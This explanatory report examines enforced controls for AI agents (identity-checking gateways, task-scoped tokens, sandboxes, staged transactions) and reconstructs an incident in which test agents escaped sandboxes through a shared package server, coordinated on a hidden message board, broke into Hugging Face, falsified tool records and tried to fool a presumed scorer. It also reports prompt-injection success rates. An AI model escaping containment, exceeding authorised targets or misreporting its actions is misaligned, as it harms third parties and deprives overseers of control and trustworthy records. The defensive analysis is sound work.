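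A comparison on nine incidents shows more clearly what the identity check adds: the full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments blocked four. In the other five, someone other than the owner requested an action the owner was allowed to take, so a policy that ignores identity must allow the action for both people or block it for both. Kodathala wrote both versions, so the comparison doesn't measure how well other companies' products perform.

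The identity check doesn't help when hostile text reaches the agent while its owner is using it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it did so using a list of known payees, and any policy engine with the same list would have blocked them too. Both models in this test had resisted all 20 attacks without a defence, so the gateway did not lower the number of successful attacks. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%.

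Rule 4 in the example policy has the same drawback. Changing it from "deny" to "ask" would let the firm pay new suppliers, but an attacker's account also looks like a new supplier's, so the employee would have to confirm the account number another way, such as by calling Acme.

Evaluating the policy took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. This figure apparently excludes the trip to another machine, which is the main delay that an outside check adds. A comparable system that looks up its policy in the cloud has a reported median delay of 53 milliseconds. As with Aegis, both delays are small compared with the time a model takes to respond.

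### Permissions that expire and cover one task

The IETF draft that Zhao and colleagues used for their audit of emails also describes how an agent should get its permissions. It grew out of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by staff at six companies, including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group adopted the proposal and had replaced it with its own version by September 2026.

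The July version of the proposal builds on OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access. The user logs in to an authorization server and approves what the agent has requested. The server then issues a token that identifies the agent, the user and the access granted. The agent presents the token to the bank and never receives the user's password.

Kasselman and colleagues require an agent's credentials to expire and recommend making them short-lived. They advise against fixed API keys, which usually last a long time and don't show who is using them. They also forbid giving the model access to credentials, so that an injection can't make it reveal them. The harness can add the token after the model produces the call.

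An expiry time limits how long a token works, but not what the agent uses it for, and the same token usually works for many payments. The proposal also includes a transaction token, which covers one transaction and becomes invalid if someone changes a detail such as the amount. These tokens are mainly meant for use inside a service, so the bank would exchange the agent's token for a transaction token before passing the order between its own programs. This protects the order after it reaches the bank, but does not prevent the agent from requesting the wrong payment.

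A deployer can apply the same idea earlier, at the policy enforcement point. The authorization server could sign a permission p of this form:

p = Sign(agent, user, task, tool, H(arguments), expiry, n)

Here H is a hash function and n is a single-use number. To apply rule 6, the enforcement point checks the signature, hashes the arguments of the proposed call, compares the result with the hash in the permission, checks the time and marks n as used. If an injection changes the account number after the approval, the hashes differ. If the agent repeats the payment, n is no longer valid. The server can also withdraw a permission early. Under the proposal, services may not then rely on an earlier decision they have stored.

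None of this helps if the server grants the wrong permission. A person or a model has to translate a task such as "prepare for the meeting with Acme" into a list of permissions, a step that Kasselman and colleagues leave out of scope. If a model compiles the list after reading untrusted text, an attacker can influence which permissions the agent requests. CaMeL reduces this risk by writing its plan before the agent reads such text.

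### A click in the agent's window and a grant from a server

As the case of email tx-23 showed, the working-group draft doesn't accept a confirmation in the agent's interface as authorization. The bank can't verify such a confirmation, because the click passes through the harness, which also words the question and reports the answer. A faulty or compromised harness could report a click that never happened, and the bank couldn't tell.

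Under the proposal, the authorization server contacts the user directly, for example through a notification on the user's phone. If the user approves, the server issues a grant that the bank can check without trusting the harness. For the payment of 9,000 euros, rule 7 would start this process, and the grant would satisfy rule 6.

Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for such notifications doesn't fit confirmations that become necessary halfway through a task, and that this may need more design work. The server can also show the user only what it has received. If the agent describes the payment as "Acme, March invoice" and the notification omits the account number, the user may give valid approval for a payment to a thief.

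### Isolating files, processes and the network

An enforcement point covers only the calls that pass through it, so the deployer has to close the other routes. A sandbox does this by restricting what programs can reach on the agent's machine.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, use one in their system. It copies the working folder and lets each command write only to the copy. It allows commands to read the system files they need and blocks the network by default. If a tool has to go online, its requests pass through a proxy that permits only listed hosts and logs the traffic. Each kind of isolation still leaves some risk:

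| Isolated resource | Typical limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Write access only to a copy of the working folder | Somebody copies a harmful change back to the original |
| Processes | Every program that a command starts has the same limits as the command | A program misuses something that the limits permit |
| Network | Connections only to listed hosts | The agent uploads private data to a listed host that accepts uploads |

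The limit on processes matters because optional checks in the harness may approve a command without controlling the programs it starts, as Zou and colleagues point out.

Kodathala recommends connecting the agent to an internal network where the gateway is the only way out. The gateway also keeps the passwords and keys. The agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway inserts it only after allowing the call. If a built-in tool bypasses the gateway, it has no secret to use and nowhere to send data. These measures depend on the deployer, and a single tool left on by mistake can undo them. aiAuthZ therefore includes a program that scans the harness's settings for such tools.

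Sandboxes often contain shared services. For example, developers need software packages, so an operator who blocks the internet may provide an internal server that downloads packages on request. The sandbox rules let the agent contact this server, and the server can contact the internet. The server is a deputy in Hardy's sense. If the agent can make it fetch any address, or can exploit a bug in it, the agent has internet access even if the sandbox rules block it.

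Like a shared folder, such a server can also become an undeclared channel between agents, so the operator has to treat it as part of the boundary. The server should have few privileges of its own, check each request against the identity of the agent that sent it, and keep a log that the agents can't change. A package server at OpenAI played a part in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

### Harm from a sequence of permitted steps

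The example policy requires approval for payments above 1,000 euros. An agent could pay 9,000 euros to the same supplier in ten payments of 900, and rule 5 would allow each one. The agent could do this without being hostile, since a model that is denied one large payment may look for another way to complete its task.

Chen and colleagues explain the general problem by arguing that a check can't distinguish a harmful run from a harmless one if the part it inspects is identical in both. For example, a rule that inspects one call at a time can't distinguish the tenth payment of 900 euros from the first. Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of argument for incomplete logs.

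The solution here is for the enforcement point to track the total S that the firm has paid each supplier this week, and allow a new payment a only if S + a ≤ L. With a limit L of 5,000 euros, it would stop the sixth payment. If the firm runs several payments agents, they need to share one total, since otherwise each could spend up to the limit.

A running total works for money because it is obvious what to add up. Lotfi and colleagues give two examples, neither involving an attacker, in which the relevant quantity is less obvious. An agent that manages a 5G network may repeatedly reduce the capacity reserved for public safety services. Each reduction passes its local check, but together they keep the services from recovering within the required time. A hospital agent may speed up several discharges, each for a good reason, and violate an observation period that applies to the patients as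 a group.

These are hypothetical cases in a paper without experiments, so they show that the problem is possible, not that it is common. Lotfi and colleagues also find weaknesses in the available remedies. Rules that a model extracts from a written standard may be incomplete or wrong. Hand-written rules can cover a whole run, but they catch only the sequences that their writers anticipated. Most systems enforce their rules on one agent at a time, so they miss harm that several agents cause together.

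### Staging actions before they take effect

Cordon postpones the decision until the end of the task, when more of the history is available. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is normal, but the message may contain the key.

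Cordon groups these steps into a transaction, a set of changes that take effect together or not at all. It gives each tool result an identifier and records which later results, files and messages draw on it. It writes the agent's file changes to a separate copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real, and holds messages, payments and other outside actions in an outbox. At the end, Cordon follows the links from the logs through the summary to the message. If the policy doesn't permit data from those logs in the channel, Cordon deletes the message and discards the changed files.

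Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Setup | Stopped in time | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Existing kinds of defence | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues built the tasks around five kinds of harm that Cordon's rules cover and wrote their own versions of the existing defences, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The test shows that a check at the end of a task can use evidence that single checks lack, but it doesn't measure how often Cordon would miss kinds of harm they hadn't considered. Cordon didn't reduce the agent's success rate on parts of two benchmarks with ordinary tasks.

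The results for undoing file changes are more convincing because the comparison is simpler. The researchers ran five failed tasks three times each, undid the changes and checked whether work could continue. Cordon passed all 15 checks and took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. Two common ways of undoing changes with Git, a version-control tool, passed none because they left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. A more thorough method passed 12 but didn't restore changed file permissions.

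The 45 tasks took 31.4 seconds on average with Cordon when every request was approved, compared with 25.6 without it. The average was 23.6 seconds when risky requests were rejected, mostly because Cordon ended some tasks early, so users shouldn't expect ordinary tasks to get faster.

Cordon can undo a change only while it controls the change. Once a bank has received a payment order, Cordon can record the payment and help someone request the money back. It also can't undo what an unsupported plugin does, so it either blocks such plugins or records that they acted outside its control. Staging works better for a message that can wait until the end of a task than for a payment that must be confirmed before the agent can take its next step. For that kind of action, the deployer still needs a check when the agent makes the call.

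### People who approve by habit

The protection an "ask" verdict gives depends on how carefully the user answers. Users may approve permissions as carelessly as Willison predicted, even through a notification on their phone. Such an approval proves that it came from the user, but the user may not have read the request.

Users understandably get into the habit of approving requests when nearly all of them are harmless. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful request about once every 25 days. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder included "psychological acceptability" among their principles, meaning that a protection should be easy enough for people to use correctly as a matter of routine.

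Cordon asked for approval between 36 and 45 times in its 45 risky tasks, or roughly once per task. The test used fixed approval policies, so it did not measure how well people answer these requests. At present, each approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time, so an earlier approval cannot authorise something different later. Chen and colleagues want to reduce the number of requests by reusing approvals within a narrow scope.

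A deployer can make the remaining requests more useful. Rules can decide routine cases, as rule 5 does for small payments, and deny actions that have no legitimate purpose. Each request can show the payee, the amount, the source of the account number and whether the firm has paid that account before. Reviewing all of a task's staged actions together would let a person see ten payments to one supplier, a pattern that is easy to miss across ten separate requests, though people can skim a long list too. For the largest payments, the firm can require a second person's approval, which adds protection only if that person checks the account number independently.

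## What the records showed in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A shared package server gave them a route to the internet and a place to leave messages for one another. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found while working at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

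### The test and the shared server

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given vulnerability in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model trained for persistence and teamwork, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

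Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Each agent worked in its own container, without direct internet access. When it needed a software package, it requested the package from a server inside OpenAI's research network. The server ran a program called Artifactory and could fetch packages from outside the network.

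### From the first note to the July repair

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access, but OpenAI's report doesn't mention any action that followed.

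Agents gained administrator control of the server on 26 June. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The agents' traffic overloaded the server on 4 July. While investigating the outage the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, removed the login that agents had shared, and blocked the vulnerable function. On 6 July they started a new server without the old messages, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

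By 16:01 UTC the next day, 8 July, agents were using the channel again, leaving messages in folder names instead of in files. This required only the access they needed to install packages. The repair had closed one way of taking over the server, but agents could still write where other agents could read.

### The attack on Hugging Face

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They had quickly worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but believed that a model would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in a forbidden way. OpenAI ran no such check, but much of the agents' joint work went into trying to fool one. They turned to Hugging Face partly to try to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues think learning this mattered more to the agents than stealing solutions, whereas OpenAI emphasizes the solutions.

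On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, another step in the attack exposed credentials for Hugging Face's own production systems, and that afternoon an agent ran its first command there. The agents started with control of one worker, a program that processes datasets, and in under 13 hours had administrator-level access in several parts of the infrastructure. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

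About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face counted some 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, and the investigators couldn't determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system on 16 July, before anyone had connected the intrusion to OpenAI. OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, concerned unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion, and its investigators had also found OpenAI's server name and the same outside storage account. The companies connected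 the intrusion to OpenAI by comparing records that each had kept separately.

### Separations that OpenAI assumed but did not enforce

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but gave them all access to the same server. The server's software isn't specifically designed to keep users' activity separate. An agent could see which packages others were requesting and could leave something for them to find. Separate containers didn't prevent this because an agent could do both without entering another's container.

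The separation from the internet had a similar gap. Agents found ways to make the package server forward their requests to outside sites, which made it a confused deputy. OpenAI now acknowledges that banning direct internet access is not enough if an agent can reach a shared service that is connected to the internet.

The end of a run also did not reliably separate one group of agents from the next. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found a signing key and working code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server, and used them to regain administrator access.

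The task instructions set a boundary by telling each agent to use only the specified vulnerability and warning that other approaches would fail. Many agents understood that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A few held back from particular steps, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by the start of the attack joined in.

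A server that accepted only requests for approved packages and gave agents nowhere to write would have enforced the first two separations in code. It might still have failed, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the server. OpenAI concludes that each protection needs a second, independent one behind it, which seems right when thousands of agents can look for flaws at once.

### Who could have seen the messages

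The messages were stored on OpenAI's own server, many of them in abbreviated English, so staff with access to its storage could have read them. Employees had noticed the board by late May and again on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI had no procedure for stopping a run when agents sent each other unauthorised messages.

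OpenAI does not report that anyone saw the new board between 8 July and the alert on 19 July. The agents didn't report it. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person about the misconduct, and none of them did.

Someone reading the messages couldn't have reliably told who had sent them, because agents could post under any name they chose. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages, and 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

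Agents treated messages from other agents as assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that started with a single coordinating agent. Agents also asked one another for permission. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the plan. In another case, an agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead. Nobody at OpenAI took part in either decision, so a log entry of "approved" would have been misleading.

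### Notes that outlasted the agents

The board also served as shared memory, although OpenAI hadn't set it up for that. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent used them to plan work for hundreds of other agents, so the knowledge outlasted the run that produced it.

OpenAI's repair on 6 July completely erased the first board, but agents had created another within three days. Erasing a memory store does not remove what a model has learned from using it, and OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while the first board and internet access were available. In some training runs, agents had also earned rewards after improvising ways to communicate.

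An operator correcting a contaminated memory store therefore also has to find out which models trained while agents were using it. On 25 July, OpenAI went further and stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives.

### What the investigators had to work with

Wijk and colleagues used two main records:

| Record | Contents | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the message board | 1.2 million entries, which they pieced together into over 70,000 messages and files | Leaves out some messages sent elsewhere. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had regained control of the server |
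| Agent transcripts | About 1,300 runs, including the models' reasoning | No times for individual actions, some missing activity, some falsified tool records |

To check whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent look for the action that had written each one. It found the action for 93 messages and a probable author for six more. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' message-board activity. The rest was missing mostly because some containers had reset and some transcripts ended early.

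An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, was much less complete. A similar check found that it included the writers of only three out of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. Someone with only those transcripts would have had an enormous amount to read and little indication of how much was missing. OpenAI could measure the gap because the board was a separate record of the same activity.

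The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but not the times of individual actions, which a standard trace would have recorded. The investigators estimated these from points where the real time appeared, for example in a website's reply. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The method is least reliable where known times are sparse, and the test included few such stretches.

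In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their own tool use. The falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers can't rule out subtler ones. The agents said they aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure, because OpenAI supplied those transcripts. The monitors may use different logs, but neither report resolves the discrepancy.

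Agents also edited or deleted copies of logs they could access. This didn't affect the transcripts the investigators read, because the authoritative log was kept out of the agents' reach.

### More evidence than people could read

The investigators spent six days on site, over three visits. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search, classify and summarise them. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

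The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, too much for three people to check properly. One analyst missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a malicious code change without making clear that the agent behind it had disguised it as harmless. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of them, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

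GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used to analyze the transcripts, had also taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they acknowledge that they might not have noticed. The same doubt applies to the count of about 700 attackers, which comes from the model's classification of the transcripts. The number of messages is more reliable because the investigators could count entries on the board directly.

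Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack from its side. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company first tried frontier models, but their guardrails blocked the analysis of malicious software, so it switched to a model called GLM. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar blocks until OpenAI gave them a version without the cyber classifiers. A company that expects to investigate attacks this way should arrange access to a suitable model in advance.

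### The causes and remedies OpenAI names

OpenAI traces the causes to alignment as well as security. It describes "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, long and persistent work, and messages that drew agents away from their goals, though it doesn't say outright that alignment failed. The longer an agent worked and the harder its task, the more likely it was to use the board.

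The "outlier" description fits the combination of events better than the behaviour itself. OpenAI's review found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, unauthorised communication stayed about as common but became more serious, as agents shared more data they weren't supposed to. Some of this behaviour was rewarded, as when one agent copied a hidden reference program instead of recreating it and received full credit for a correct answer.

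As of 26 August, OpenAI had made or announced changes in four areas:

- **Security:** It removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents ran. High-risk agents must run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network restrictions, and may not reach the open internet through another service.
- **Monitoring:** Models check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and eventually to cover all work in which a model has tools. If staff called out for a serious alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the work.
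- **Alignment:** OpenAI is adding penalties for unsafe behaviour during training, more training on dealing with unverified messages from other agents, and thresholds for intervening in a training run.
- **Incident response:** A new protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run.

The last change addresses the decision of 27 June most directly, because the alert that day worked and the responders interpreted it correctly. OpenAI says its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but that alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the agents.

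OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the activity. It says its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is plausible, but ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so flagging that work wouldn't show that the classifiers can distinguish the attack on Hugging Face from the assigned work.

A second safeguard, a model that reviews risky tool calls before they run, provides more relevant evidence. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many transcripts it tested or how often the reviewer raised false alarms. In another experiment, the production harness and system prompt cut the agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. That is a large reduction, but OpenAI had launched tens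 of thousands of agents, and a method one agent discovered could spread to hundreds through the board.

Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions, but they didn't test these or any other safeguards. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's planned remedies and handling of the incident, the full extent of the security breach, and how training had produced the behaviour. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't investigate the earlier boards in training or the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. They couldn't run the research model or collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they can't vouch for the claims in OpenAI's report because they hadn't seen it before publication. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where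 the text says so.

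## Whether these measures matter more than alignment training and guardrails

Advocates of enforced boundaries and good records tend to make three different claims, sometimes together. The most modest is that alignment training and guardrails are insufficient, which almost everyone accepts, including companies that train the models. A stronger claim is that enforced boundaries take priority, so a deployer should set them up before relying on the model's good behaviour. People disagree about this. The strongest claim is that boundaries could replace training and guardrails altogether, which few people, if any, defend.

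### Who holds which claim

OWASP calls for "hard-controls, not soft-guardrails", which sounds like a case for replacement. In context, the phrase is about steering agents while they run, and OWASP mentions training only as one way an agent can pick up unintended goals. This makes it an argument for priority, and OWASP gives no measurements to support it. (Staff at Zenity, which sells agent security, coordinate a closely related standard.)

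Nian and colleagues want auditability to be a basic design requirement, but they don't rank it above other measures. They write that blocking harmful actions "matters a great deal" and that better alignment helps. They object that neither shows anyone afterwards what a particular system did, so nobody could audit even a perfectly aligned model if its logs were poor. This is a reason to think that alignment and guardrails are not enough on their own, but not that auditability matters more.

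AlSayyad and colleagues disagree with OWASP about boundaries, although both want traceable agents. They consider conventional methods such as "API boundary control", input filters and carefully worded prompts insufficient, and want security to shift from guarding perimeters towards observing how an agent reasons. This ranking is an opinion, since they report no security tests.

Ariel Assaraf argues in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that these measures matter more than alignment training and guardrails. He writes, "A system prompt can describe a boundary. It cannot enforce one." He cites a security test in which a configuration error gave a Gemini agent internet access, and it entered three real systems before it detected the mistake and stopped. Network isolation, a list of permitted targets and an independent check on each action could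 have prevented this. Assaraf runs Coralogix, which sells such tools, but his example is fair. The model also deserves some credit, because it stopped without any outside control.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who has no product to sell, also puts these measures first, advising designers to assume that a model will be tricked and to limit the damage. The CaMeL and FIDES papers start from the same assumption and show that rules in code can stop many attacks, though agents then complete fewer tasks.

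Model developers also accept that alignment training and guardrails are not enough. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI sells models, so it has an interest in that ranking, just as vendors of security tools have an interest in the opposite one.

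None of these people or organisations argues in writing that boundaries could replace training. That position would be hard to defend, for reasons given below.

### An attacker who can try again

The best-known argument for priority is that an attacker can retry against a defence that works only most of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

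P = 1 - (1 - p)^n

| Success rate of one attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 18% | 86% |

If an attacker makes n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the probability P that at least one succeeds is roughly n × p when that product is small. An attacker facing a model trained to be ten times as resistant therefore needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success, which may not be much of an obstacle when each attempt takes only one email. To keep the total risk below 1% over 10,000 attempts, a defence would have to fail less than once in a million attempts.

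Real attempts aren't independent, though, and measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. Gray Swan, a company that sells security tests for AI, tested several Claude models with single and repeated attempts. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others are Anthropic's results, quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

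| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent falls for every attack in one task out of ten and resists every attack in the other nine. An attacker who picks one task at random has a 10% chance of success, whether they try once or a hundred times. An attacker who can switch to other tasks or victims regains most of the benefit of retrying. If 1,000 firms ran an agent with the 2.0% rate and each received 15 attempts, about 20 would be breached.

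An attacker can't get past a fixed rule by retrying the same call. A policy that forbids payments to accounts outside the supplier spreadsheet rejects every such request, so the attacker has to find a different call that the policy allows. But an attacker who finds a gap in the rules can use it every time until somebody closes it.

### Judgement, changes of model and evidence

Because a rule in code doesn't depend on the model's judgement, it also keeps working when the model changes. The deployer usually can't retrain the model and may replace it within months. In a later round of Gray Swan's tests, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeded ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A firm that switched from Argon to Nemotron to save money would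 lose nearly all the protection that training had provided, but its payment limit would work as before.

A limit also caps the loss. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding and could cost a firm 100,000 euros, for an average loss of 2,000 euros. Training that halves the chance reduces the average loss to 1,000 euros. A payment limit of 5,000 euros reduces it to 100 euros, and the two together reduce it to 50 euros. This is a good argument for having a limit but not for neglecting training, which still halves the average loss when a limit is in place. The limit is worth even more to a firm that couldn't survive losing 100,000 euros, because it rules out a loss of that size, while training only makes one less likely.

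Nian and colleagues add that many failures originate outside the model. A tool may behave differently after an update, a developer may change a skill, or a person may approve the wrong request. Training can't cover changes made to a plugin afterward. Nian and colleagues cite Li and Zhao's argument that an agent does harm when it uses more authority than its user granted, and that the model can't tell from the text it reads how much authority that is. This seems right when the limits exist only in a permissions database. In many ordinary cases, however, the request gives a good idea of what the user wants, and a model can learn to respect that.

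Nian and colleagues also cite a second paper by Li and Zhao, which found that training a model to resist attacks can make it a worse agent without protecting it from capable attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It describes training a model to attack the company's other models and using the successful attacks to improve them, and OpenAI says they remain highly capable. The two findings needn't conflict, because they concern different models and methods, but the older finding is no longer a reason to assume that such training fails.

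Better models affect the need for evidence less than they affect the other arguments for these measures. When an agent does something harmful, the deployer needs to know what happened, however unlikely the failure was. The deployer also needs a record of blocked actions, because somebody has to decide whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker manipulated it. If a person overrides a block, the deployer needs to know who.

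### How well current models and guardrails resist

A reply to the argument about repeated attempts is that p has fallen a lot. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 counted as a resistant model although a third of attackers with ten attempts got through. By July 2026, the figure for Opus 5 was 2.0% with 15 attempts. (Gray Swan's set of attacks may have changed in between, so the two figures show a direction, not an exact rate of progress.)

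In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the company reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it included. The Opus 5 figures are therefore a reasonable guide to the newer model:

| Model | Who reported it | Attempts allowed | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 | 0.2% |
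| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 15 | 8.5% |

OpenAI's figures come from 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests, covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. OpenAI ran Astra with its safeguards on. The two companies got different results for the same GPT-5.6 Sol, so their tests or settings must have differed, and subtracting 2.0 from 8.5 is not a valid way to compare Opus with Astra. But the much larger gap between Opus 5 and Sol in Anthropic's comparison suggests that Claude models were ahead in the summer.

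OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in internal tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. This is weaker evidence than the outside test because the attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses in training. Attackers who adapt to a defence often have higher success rates than those measured in fixed tests. In a public contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

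Guardrails can help a great deal too. VentureBeat reported that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's added safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them, so the safeguards stopped about 98% of the attacks that would have fooled the model. With Opus 5, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, the 95% upper confidence limit.

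The results depend heavily on what the agent is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and within 200 attempts attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. Safeguards that stop most single attempts may add much less protection against someone who keeps trying. Cheaper models can also be less resistant. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse than larger Claude models on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly when using a computer through the screen, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

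Some evidence comes from outside the companies' own tests. Willison (2026), who has criticised weak defences for years, described a public challenge in which people emailed an OpenClaw assistant to try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules in its prompt. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, and Willison wrote that the companies' training does appear to make these attacks much harder. If each attempt had even a 0.1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have worked. However, the participants were volunteers, and an attacker who stood to gain a million euros might have put more effort into each email.

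Much of the 2025 literature therefore underrates training. Opus 5's level of resistance may be enough for an agent that summarises newsletters, but a 2.0% chance of failure over 15 attempts is too high for one that can move large sums, unless code also limits its actions.

### Harm within an agent's permissions

Fixed rules are a poor way to judge actions that an agent has permission to take. A sales agent needs to read customer records and email colleagues, so the policy allows both. If a colleague asks only for a customer's phone number and the agent sends the whole customer file, each call is permitted but the result is wrong. Nian and colleagues list this kind of case as an open problem, since a policy against disclosing anything that could identify a customer doesn't yet translate into a rule that a program can check.

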